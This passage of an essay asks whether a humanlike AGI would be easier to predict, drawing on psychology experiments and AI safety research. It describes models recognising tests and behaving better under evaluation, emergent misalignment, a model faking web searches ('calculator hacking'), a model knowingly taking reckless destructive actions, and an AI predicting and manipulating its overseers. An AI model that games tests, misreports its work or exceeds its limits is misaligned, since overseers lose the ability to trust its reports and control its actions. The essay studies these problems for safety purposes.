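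People make the same error when they predict how others will react. Van Boven and colleagues think that people predict another person's reaction by working out how they themselves would react in that person's situation, then adjusting for differences between them. In one experiment, people on their way into or out of a campus gym read about three hikers lost in the woods without food or water. Of those who hadn't yet exercised, 57 per cent thought the hikers would find thirst worse than hunger. Of those who had just exercised, and were thirsty, 88 per cent did. Their predictions about themselves changed by almost the same amount. In a statistical analysis, exercise and thirst affected what people predicted for the hikers only by affecting what they predicted for themselves.

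That is good evidence for premise 1, that people predict one another largely by simulation, at least where bodily feelings are concerned. It is also evidence that simulation depends on irrelevant facts, such as whether the predictor has just been on a treadmill. The two groups made different predictions about the hikers, so at least one group was wrong.

People can also stop relying on their own state when the other person seems unlike them. In a similar experiment, some students ate salty snacks without water and others ate them with water. When the lost hikers shared the students' politics, 71 per cent of the thirsty students and 20 per cent of the others expected thirst to bother the hikers most. When the hikers had opposing politics, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent, although Democrats and Republicans get equally thirsty. So whether the woman at the vendor draws on her own feelings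 could depend mostly on whether she sees the assistant as one of her own kind, and little on which drives they share.

Even a predictor who has the right feeling may not use it well. Van Boven, Loewenstein and David Dunning asked people to name the lowest price for which they would dance to "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Those who faced a real performance wanted $53 on average, and those who only imagined one wanted $21. Both groups also predicted the price of somebody else who faced a real performance. The first group predicted $19 on average and the second $13. The first group would have been about right on average if they had given their own price, but they supposed that other people were much less easily embarrassed than they were.

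This bears on Milgram's result, because fear of embarrassment is one reason people keep obeying. To predict the result, the forecasters would have had to produce that fear in themselves and then believe that other people feel it just as strongly.

### A remark in a waiting room

Kerry Kawakami and three co-authors (2009) compared what people expect to do when they hear a racist remark with what they actually do. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong 2009) describes the experiment, which had 120 volunteers, none of them black. Some each sat in a room with two actors, one black and one white. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on his way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a disparaging comment about black people, or used a racist slur. When the black actor came back, the volunteer filled in a survey about their mood and chose one of the actors as a partner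 for a word task. The other volunteers only heard about these events and predicted how they would react.

Between 10 and 20 per cent of the people who imagined the scene expected to choose the white man, while 63 per cent of those who were there chose him. The people who imagined it also expected to be very upset, but among those who were there, people who heard a remark reported no more distress than people who heard none.

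People still predicted poorly when they saw the scene in more detail. Another group watched a video of it from the volunteer's point of view, and only 17 per cent said that they would choose the white man, while 73 per cent of people in the real situation did. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists*, more than half of the 196 participants weren't white, and the non-white participants were as likely as the white ones to prefer the white man.

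People can easily tell a researcher that they would shun a racist, but Yong argues that those in the room were also being watched by a researcher and could have shunned him just as easily. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie suggested another explanation, reported in the Yale Daily News. People who read about the scene or watched it were thinking of themselves as egalitarians, they proposed, whereas those in the room may have been thinking of themselves as cooperative participants in a study. Milgram similarly thought that his subjects gave the shocks out of a sense of duty as subjects. If that is right, the pretend input lacked the role of participant. The students at their desks and the viewers of the video knew that the people in the room had agreed to take part in an experiment, but they hadn't agreed to it themselves.

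Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) conclude in a later review, *Confronting intergroup bias*, that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. Two of the three also worked on the original study, so the review isn't an independent check.

The forecasters here overestimated how strong a feeling would be, while the smokers underestimated it. So the woman at the vendor couldn't correct her simulations with a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone feels things more strongly than she can imagine. She would have to know in advance which error she was making.

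### Circumstances that change people

Some teachers try to help people understand disability by having them simulate it, for example by wearing a blindfold or using a wheelchair, so that they have a real experience to draw on instead of an imagined one. Van Boven and colleagues report that this makes people like disabled people more and feel more sympathy for them. But it also makes people think them less competent, because an hour in a blindfold shows what it is like to become blind, not what it is like to live with blindness. A person who has been blind for ten years has learned how to get about, and may have come to care about different things.

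A stronger input therefore doesn't help with this kind of error, and it may make matters worse by making the predictor more confident. Van Boven and colleagues describe a related finding in which women who had just given birth reported more understanding of other new mothers than pregnant women did, but were no better at telling what another new mother was thinking or feeling.

Power over others is the circumstance people most often say changes a person. An official may sincerely expect to use his office well, yet be unable to tell by imagining it how holding the office will change him. Milgram's experiment in which people chose the shocks themselves is a small test of a cruder idea, that complete power over a helpless person immediately brings out a hidden wish to hurt him. In nearly all cases it didn't, and 28 of the 40 people never went above 75 volts. But they had power for less than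 an evening, over one stranger, with a scientist watching. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how someone would act after running a department for ten years, when people no longer say no to him.

The woman at the vendor faces this problem with a human bookkeeper too, but she can usually find somebody who has been through the same change. Many people have held power, gone blind or emigrated and can describe what it was like, but nobody has yet lived as an AGI.

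### An assistant with no body and no colleagues

An assistant that learned and felt as people do might never be hungry or tired. It might have no peers, depend on nobody for food, wages or company, and have no reason to fear prison. The woman could list these differences quickly, but she would find it much harder to make a decision as if they applied to her, because she can't switch off her dependence on other people. She has never been without it and usually doesn't notice its effects.

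Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that there is less evidence on removing an input than on adding one. Besides the example of hungry people and cake, they cite an experiment in which people who owned an object overestimated how much they would value it if they didn't own it. The object was a coffee mug they had owned for only a short time, and they still could not fully imagine being without it. It should be harder to imagine having no colleagues, friends or employer.

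Suppose the director notices the assistant looking at the invoices and tells it to leave the supplier alone. Milgram's results suggest that the woman would underestimate how many human bookkeepers would obey. It isn't clear which way she would be wrong about the assistant. If nothing in its circumstances can embarrass it, it might refuse more easily than any of Milgram's subjects did. If it strongly wants approval and the director is the only person it ever talks to, it might obey him more readily than a bookkeeper who also has a spouse and a colleague to talk to.

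A predictor can sometimes experience a mild version of the circumstances she is imagining. Loran Nordgren and colleagues found that people who were cold, tired or excluded were more likely than comfortable people to call the corresponding interrogation technique torture. So she could stay up all night before predicting what a sleepless colleague would do. But she can't exist as a thousand copies, or think a thousand times faster, at which speed a one-minute wait for a colleague's reply would feel like nearly 17 hours.

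A predictor will still try to imagine herself in circumstances she has never faced. In an experiment by Van Boven and colleagues, 139 students thought about either Tom, a man with testicular cancer, or Sheila, a woman whose son nearly died during birth. Students said they had put themselves in the person's place even when that person was of the opposite sex, though somewhat less than when the person was of their own sex. About half could think of a similar experience of their own, such as a serious case of flu or an unfair grade. Someone asked to imagine being one of a thousand copies of the same mind will probably also think of something in her own life that seems similar.

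The assistant's upbringing might be just as strange. Byrnes points out that if developers can run a brain-like AGI much faster than a brain, thousands of hours of conversation with a human family would take up most of the training time, and companies that skipped it would get ahead. He speculates that the AGI might learn about people mostly by watching videos at high speed. Such an assistant would know how people treat one another only from watching them, whereas every human has experienced other people's reactions since birth.

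The assistant would also go on learning after its release. Its developers can choose only its childhood, and Byrnes expects that to matter less and less as it gains experience. If he is roughly right, what the vendor learned about the assistant before selling it will go out of date. The woman could allow for changes in a friend who moved abroad ten years ago, because she has some idea of what moving abroad does to people, but she may not know how the assistant's experiences would change it.

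Byrnes also expects that where many AGIs compete, their owners will feel pressure to replace generous ones with ruthless and selfish ones. If he is right, a prediction that was accurate for this year's assistant might not hold for its successor, even if both have the same name.

### Herd's objection

Seth Herd doubts that human instincts would produce decent behaviour outside human society. If he is right, an AGI could have all the internal traits that make people good and still not behave well, which also matters for predicting its choices.

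Slavery and genocide show how much the setting matters, but the people who took part in them were being pushed by their society to do terrible things. The same is true on a small scale in Milgram's laboratory, where people gave mild shocks when left to choose for themselves and severe ones when an authority told them to. Somebody who replied to Herd made the related point that peer pressure is an important source of human wrongdoing and a language model has no peer group. An assistant outside human society would escape the pressure to join in cruelty as well as the pressure to behave well.

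Nobody knows which would matter more. Almost the only people with normal instincts and no society are feral children and others who grew up in extreme deprivation, and they suffered too much harm to serve as a guide. Herd's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt predictions about an AGI's conduct than to expect that conduct to be bad. This is still a serious problem for premise 3, because someone could copy the machinery behind human decisions perfectly and leave out something outside the brain that those decisions depended on.

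### Using science where imagination fails

A defender of predictability can reply that prediction doesn't require imagining oneself in another's place. Anyone who has read Milgram can now forecast obedience better than the psychiatrists did, without being able to feel what his subjects felt. Researchers repeated the experiment in Princeton, Munich, Rome, South Africa and Australia, and by Milgram's account they found somewhat more obedience each time, with 85 per cent in Munich. A forecast for Munich based on his original result would have been about 20 points too low, a much smaller error than the psychiatrists' 64 points.

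The economist Robin Hanson used this approach on a large scale in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation of a particular person's brain. Hanson assumes that ems will exist and be cheap to copy, then applies established findings from economics and other social sciences to work out what their society would be like. For example, if a company can copy a skilled worker for little money, ordinary supply and demand implies that the worker's wage will fall towards the cost of running a copy. Someone can follow this argument without knowing how it feels to be a copy.

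The argument about wages is strong because it assumes so little. It would hold for almost any agents, humanlike or not, as long as workers compete for jobs and employers prefer to pay less. So this part of the method doesn't make a humanlike AGI easier to predict than a language model. Findings such as Milgram's would, since they concern people in particular. But the people studied had bodies, jobs and a fear of making a scene. To apply the findings to an em, one has to decide which of these they depend on, and a list of experiments on people doesn't settle that.

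Hanson's ems are the most favourable case. An em begins with a particular person's drives and memories, so findings about people should apply to it at least in its first days. A brain-like AGI with no human past and drives that engineers wrote would differ more from the people in the experiments from the start.

Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning studied how well people apply what they have learned to a new case. Some participants owned a coffee mug or other small object and stated the lowest price they would take for it. Others made offers as buyers' agents. Their first offers were too low, because people who don't own an object underestimate how attached its owner is to it. The agents raised their offers over four rounds, but when the researchers gave the owners a different object of about the same value, the agents' first offers were again far too low. They seemed to have learned how much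 to offer for the first object without learning that owners value their possessions more than buyers expect.

This can count for Hanson as much as against him. The agents had only experience to go on, whereas a psychologist who knew that people generally want more for a thing once they own it would have made a better first offer for the new object. A scientific theory is more likely than everyday experience to carry over to a new case. But the psychologist would have been predicting the choices of more human owners, and we could not infer from even the most general finding about owners whether an assistant would become attached to a mug.

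Forecasts like Hanson's are also mostly about overall outcomes, while the vendor needs to know what one assistant will do about one set of invoices. The most relevant figure the woman could look up is that roughly two people in three went on obeying an authority they had begun to doubt. If the assistant is humanlike, she might start from that figure, which would be a better starting point than her own conviction that she would never have pressed the switch. But Milgram mentions that even moving the experiment away from Yale affected how people behaved, and the assistant's circumstances differ from those of his subjects by much more than a change of location.

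## What this kind of prediction is worth for safety

Premise 5 is that a system people can predict by imagining themselves in its place is safer than one they mispredict. But a prediction makes people safer only if it changes what someone does. Four decisions about the assistant depend on predicting its behavior: what to reward during its training, whether to release it, whether to let it carry out a particular plan, and which work to give it.

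### Four jobs for prediction

Developers need to foresee what an AI will learn from a training reward. Suppose the vendor rewards its assistant whenever a reviewer finds one of its reports easy to read. The woman at the vendor imagines being praised this way and realises that she would start leaving out awkward findings, because they take long paragraphs to explain. If the assistant is humanlike, she has found a good reason to change the reward. If it is a brain-like AGI with an engineered reward, her own fondness for praise is no guide to what it will learn, but she can still ask which reports would earn the reward.

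Imagining the kind of person who would do what the training rewards predicts a language model's behaviour only some of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three versions of a model that researchers trained on narrow sets of bad examples about medicine, finance or sport. On 168 prompts about other subjects, the three gave misaligned answers between 27 and 35 per cent of the time. Someone who reasoned that bad advice comes from a bad character would have expected this. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to repeat the effect, which found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. The same reasoning would have raised false alarms about the other ten, because one imagines the same person each time and so makes the same prediction for every model. Information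 from inside the model might help distinguish them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

A second use of prediction is to judge from tests how a system will act after release. Suppose the vendor plants a false supplier in some practice accounts and the assistant reports it. The assistant may have done so only because it realised the accounts were fake, and it might not report a real one. If it is humanlike, the woman can ask what would have made her suspicious, such as accounts that were too tidy, and build a better test. Some of this works for a language model too, since a person can see that a question looks like an exam, but she would miss other clues. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues,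 2026) had six models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. All six rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model had written a transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in the scores.

Reviewers also have to notice when a plan looks suspicious. If the assistant asks to archive the false supplier's emails a week before an audit, the woman can ask herself why she would want to do that, and investigate if she can't think of an innocent reason. This depends on harmless plans looking harmless to her. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 plans a month, one of them harmful, and 5 per cent of the harmless ones look odd to her. She then has about 50 false alarms. If the assistant thinks so differently from her that 20 per cent look odd, she has about 200, and will probably stop checking them carefully. So a humanlike AGI would make this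 job easier, at least until it had many good ideas that she couldn't follow.

A language model can also do something wrong that looks ordinary. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI's researchers call "calculator hacking". A reviewer who imagined being an employee with a sum to do would have no reason to suspect this, since an employee would just use a calculator.

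The last job is knowing when not to delegate. Experiments have shown that people misjudge which questions a language model will get wrong, and in He and colleagues' model, users can end up worse off when a chatbot becomes just good enough that they start relying on it. People's sense of what is difficult should be a better guide to the mistakes of a humanlike AGI. Imagining herself in the AGI's place would also help the woman see conflicts of interest. She wouldn't ask a bookkeeper who adores the director to investigate him, and she could apply the same rule to an assistant that wants his approval.

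### From what it does to what it wants

In each of these jobs, simulation gives predictions that depend on what the AI wants. If the assistant wants the director's approval, it will probably keep quiet; if it wants to be honest, it will probably report him. The woman can work out both predictions without learning which motive the assistant has. Simulation also suggests that she may not be able to infer the motive from its behaviour, since an embezzler who expects to be watched would keep perfect accounts.

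Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI assistant is dishonest. An honest assistant would always pass her test, and a dishonest one would pass 95 per cent of the time, because it would usually guess that it was being tested. By Bayes's rule, if the assistant passes, the chance that it is dishonest falls only to 0.095/0.995, or about 9.5 per cent. So even if she predicted its behaviour in the test perfectly, she has learned almost nothing about its motives.

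She could ask it, but people are poor at telling when another person is lying, even though they have the same kind of brain. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths.

*Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that this result is very reliably above chance, and that the effect isn't tiny by the standards of psychology. It is still of little use for making a decision. If one statement in ten is a lie and a judge of average skill calls a statement a lie, the probability that she is right is 0.047/(0.047 + 0.351), or about 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before she judged it.

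Later work has mostly confirmed this. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, 117 people averaged 55.7 per cent accuracy in detecting lies. The judges showed little consistent difference in skill, but some speakers were consistently easier to catch. In the Science News article *Lie defectives*, Bond said that whether people judge someone to be lying depends more on the liar than on the judge. He and DePaulo found that people believe liars who seem credible more often than truthful people who don't. A vendor that gave its assistant a pleasant, steady manner would therefore make it more believable whether or not it was honest.

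Simulation may even explain why lying works. A liar can imagine what an honest person would say and say that. If the listener imagines what she would say if she were lying, she gets the same answer, so she needs something the liar can't easily fake, such as a detail she can check. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that police officers and other experts detect lies little better than lay people, but that accuracy can reach about 70 per cent when people use evidence-based tools and interviewing methods.

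Software can do better as well. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues cite, untrained judges reading interview transcripts were right 54.7 per cent of the time, experts 59.4 per cent, and machine-learning methods up to 77.3 per cent. Such methods might suit the assistant, which also communicates in writing, although their accuracy varies a lot between subjects.

But people don't make good use of these methods. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, 373 participants judged whether written statements were true after seeing the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when it accused the writer of lying. Their involvement either made the machine's results worse or made no difference, partly because they overestimated their ability to spot lies. If a monitoring program warned the woman that the assistant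 was lying and the assistant's explanation sounded like something she might say herself, she could well dismiss the warning.

### When the agent can do it too

An assistant whose mind works like the woman's could also imagine itself in her place and predict which plans she would query, how long she would spend on a report on a Friday afternoon, and what excuse she would accept. Language models can already predict people fairly well without a humanlike mind. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), the best method predicted individual participants' answers with 73.9 per cent accuracy in studies that the model hadn't seen in training. So a humanlike AGI would be easier for its overseers to predict, but it could also predict them more easily, and it may have more time to do so.

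It isn't always bad for an AI to differ from humans. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to understand human strengths and weaknesses so that the systems can work well in a team. The researchers want AI to compensate for the failings of human intelligence instead of copying it.

Shared blind spots are a drawback of making an AGI humanlike. Suppose the assistant and the woman each miss 10 per cent of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of false invoices get past both. Now suppose half of each one's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, such as trusting any document with a familiar letterhead. That blind spot alone makes both miss 5 per cent of false invoices. If their other mistakes are independent, both miss only about another 0.3 per cent. The total is about 5.3 per cent, more than five times as many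 as before.

The blind spot would also affect her predictions. She would expect the assistant to catch the false invoice because she imagines that she would catch it herself. People rarely foresee their own errors by imagining the situation, as Stich's students showed with the lottery tickets. A language model that miscounts letters makes stranger mistakes, but a person checking its work is less likely to make the same ones.

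Simulation also feels just as convincing when it fails. To find out how reliable her predictions are, the woman would have to write them down and compare them with what the assistant does, which would mean running the assistant anyway.

### Running a copy before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this on a large scale at OpenAI. They took real users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counted how often the new replies fell into each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the same grader repeated the count on its real conversations. The work covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

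Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's older tests, when a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time. The older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the method didn't beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same, which was hard to beat because many rates barely changed.

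Williams and colleagues made their worst error on calculator hacking, which they predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this more to differences between their set-up and the real product than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

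These are OpenAI's findings about its own models, and they don't cover business customers. But nobody has shown that a person could predict misbehaviour rates to within a factor of two or three by imagining being the model, and the experiments on predicting people give no reason to expect that anyone could.

The method predicts the kinds of behavior it has samples of. Williams and colleagues note that a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating such rare failures by scoring each test prompt on how close the model comes to failing. The highest scores often lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale, so one can extend the line to estimate the worst case among billions of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested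 this on real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, where failure meant starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A line fitted to common prompts can't be used to predict how a model will respond to a rare kind of prompt if the test contains none of that kind.

Simulation might help most here. The woman can imagine a director threatening to have the assistant shut down, a conversation that isn't in the records, and then test how a copy of the assistant responds. She wouldn't have to imagine the response herself, so it would matter much less whether she and the assistant thought alike.

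### Forecasters and internal states

Running a copy many times takes a lot of computing power, so some researchers train a second AI to forecast what the first will do. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) did this in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The forecaster reads one such piece of reasoning and estimates how likely the model is to give the same answer again, or how much its answer depended on each part of the question. It did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did with the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

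Levy and colleagues call GPT-5.4 and Claude "naive readers" because they interpret the target model's reasoning as ordinary English, without having learned that model's habits. A person would read it the same way, as if a colleague were thinking aloud. This can mislead, because the reasoning often leaves out what determined the answer.

The forecaster worked well only when it started as a copy of the model it had to predict. This is weaker support than it seems for premise 2, which says that prediction works when two minds share machinery. Levy and colleagues mention a comparison with a network whose starting weights were random, so that network had learned nothing before training. A copy of some other capable model might have done nearly as well.

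*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) provides some evidence that imagining oneself in an AGI's place might help predict what it does. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read a prompt, and trained a second system to predict from this the average internal activity during the model's answer. Activity from one model, Qwen2.5, predicted the answers' activity in two others, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, almost as well as those models' own activity did, even though Gemma comes from a different company. Much of what is predictable about an answer probably comes from the question, which any competent reader can understand. The predictions also helped to forecast four kinds of behaviour, including deception, but some of the gains were small, and another AI judged which answers showed each behaviour.

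Forecasting the results of training is harder. According to *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models that read a training run's logs can predict its future reward much better than simple curve-fitting can, but they don't reliably identify a failing run in advance.

Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. Researchers can train a model to do better, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that the training also changes the behaviour the model is supposed to predict. After this training, a version of Llama partly described how it had behaved before.

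Reading an agent's internal states could show what it wants or knows, which simulation can't. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates that it knows at the time that they cross a line. Someone who only watched the actions, or imagined doing them, could have taken them for honest mistakes.

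### Systems that recognise tests

Testing a copy predicts its behaviour only if it behaves the same way in the test as it would after release. Language models are good at telling tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records as one or the other. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

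Li and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations, using 746 transcripts. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

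Some models mention while reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic saw this rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does it significantly more than earlier models. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often the developer's model voices such suspicions in tests and in real use, says that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of one.

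Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies with different results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that inserting or removing remarks about being in a test had little effect on open-weight models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested.

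Two other results suggest that the effect can be large. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on models whose own values biased their answers. Beginning each prompt by saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test made it modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions. Anthropic adds that the suppression may also have weakened the model's ability to recognise misuse, which would have the same result.

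Williams and colleagues' approach avoids much of the problem, because the copy is answering something a real user wrote. The simulated conversations produced signs of test recognition at rates within 2.6 times those in real use. Realistic simulation is harder when the model has to use tools, because somebody must invent what the tools return. In a trial on OpenAI's own programming work, an AI judge comparing a real record with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had access to the original code and earlier records, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

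A humanlike AGI would probably also behave better when it thought someone was checking, because people do. Someone imagining herself in its place could foresee that, but not how much better it would behave. If Byrnes is right that Approval Reward makes people take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching, the behavior of an AGI with that drive might change less between a test and real work than that of an AGI without it. That would help with testing it, whether or not anyone could predict the effect by simulation.

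### An AGI that keeps learning

The language models in these experiments mostly stay the same between releases, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning while in use. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that an AGI could gradually lose any "factory settings" for good behaviour as it learns, or deliberately discard them. He thinks people should expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

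Tests of a copy would still work, but they would go out of date, so the vendor would have to repeat them. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends continuing the checks after release. It describes measuring change by comparing a system's present answers either with those from the last check or with those from the start. The vendor would need both comparisons. If the assistant's chance of reporting a fraud fell by one percentage point each month, no monthly comparison would look alarming, but the total drop after two years would be 24 points.

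The vendor could copy the assistant with everything it has learned so far, test the copy, and then delete it. But the test would have to match what the assistant now knows. An assistant that has worked with the director for a year would notice if his writing style suddenly changed. A vendor with a new kind of AGI would also start with no old conversations to reuse, while Williams and colleagues had millions.

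Trained forecasters would go out of date for the same reason, and so would methods that depend on where a particular idea is in the network. In one respect, internal states might be easier to follow in a brain-like AGI than in a language model. If Byrnes's account of the brain is right, the AGI would have learned predictors of innate reactions, and each predictor would keep forecasting the same reaction while the thoughts that activated it changed. Developers could watch the guilt predictor, for example, and see whether it still responded to a false invoice. This is speculative, since nobody has built such a system, and it would be possible only if the developers had given the AGI something like guilt.

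Simulation needs no fresh data, so it would be available on the first day and in the middle of a crisis. It would also account for the AGI's learning, but only to the extent that experience changed the AGI as it would change a person.

### Predictable but dangerous

A dangerous agent that people can predict is arguably better than one they can't, because they can prepare for it. A firm that knows its cashier is tempted by cash can require a second signature. Without knowing what might go wrong, the firm would have to guard against everything or go unprotected.

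Suppose a humanlike assistant would attempt something harmful ten times a year, and the woman foresees and prevents 80 per cent of the attempts, so two get through. An alien assistant would attempt only three, but she foresees and prevents only 10 per cent, so on average 2.7 get through. The humanlike assistant is then safer, although it behaves worse. In general, the number that get through is f(1 − c), where f is the number of attempts and c is the share she prevents. In this example, the humanlike assistant loses its advantage if she prevents less than 73 per cent of its attempts. The evidence on how well people predict obedience and recognise lies doesn't suggest that she would prevent that many in situations that matter.

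Counting attempts also makes sense only if people can recover from the ones that succeed. If a single success could put the assistant beyond anybody's control, the relevant number is the chance that at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, for the humanlike assistant and 99.9 per cent for the alien one, so nobody should release either.

In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Seth Herd points out that people are goal-directed, deceptive, unpredictable and sometimes very dangerous. He weakly believes that it would help, on balance, if the public thought of AI this way, because they would take the danger more seriously. This benefit doesn't depend on predicting an AI's particular choices. His point that people are unpredictable also counts against assuming that a humanlike AI would be predictable.

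But the director, like the woman at the vendor, can imagine himself in the assistant's place. If the assistant wants approval, he will know to praise it, and if it feels loyalty, he will know to ask for its help before it finds the invoices. He might need technical knowledge or a lot of trial and error to manipulate a language model, but everyone has practice at manipulating people.

Making a model more predictable can also make it less safe. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that forecasts of their worst failures would come true. A model could make a forecast accurate by becoming as bad as predicted, so they let the training lower a model's risk on a prompt but never raise it. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, and the worst-case risk fell as well. A vendor that made its assistant humanlike to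 make it predictable would have no such safeguard. If it copied spite along with compassion to keep the assistant within the human range, as Byrnes's easier safety argument requires, the assistant might be easier to understand, but it would sometimes want to hurt people.
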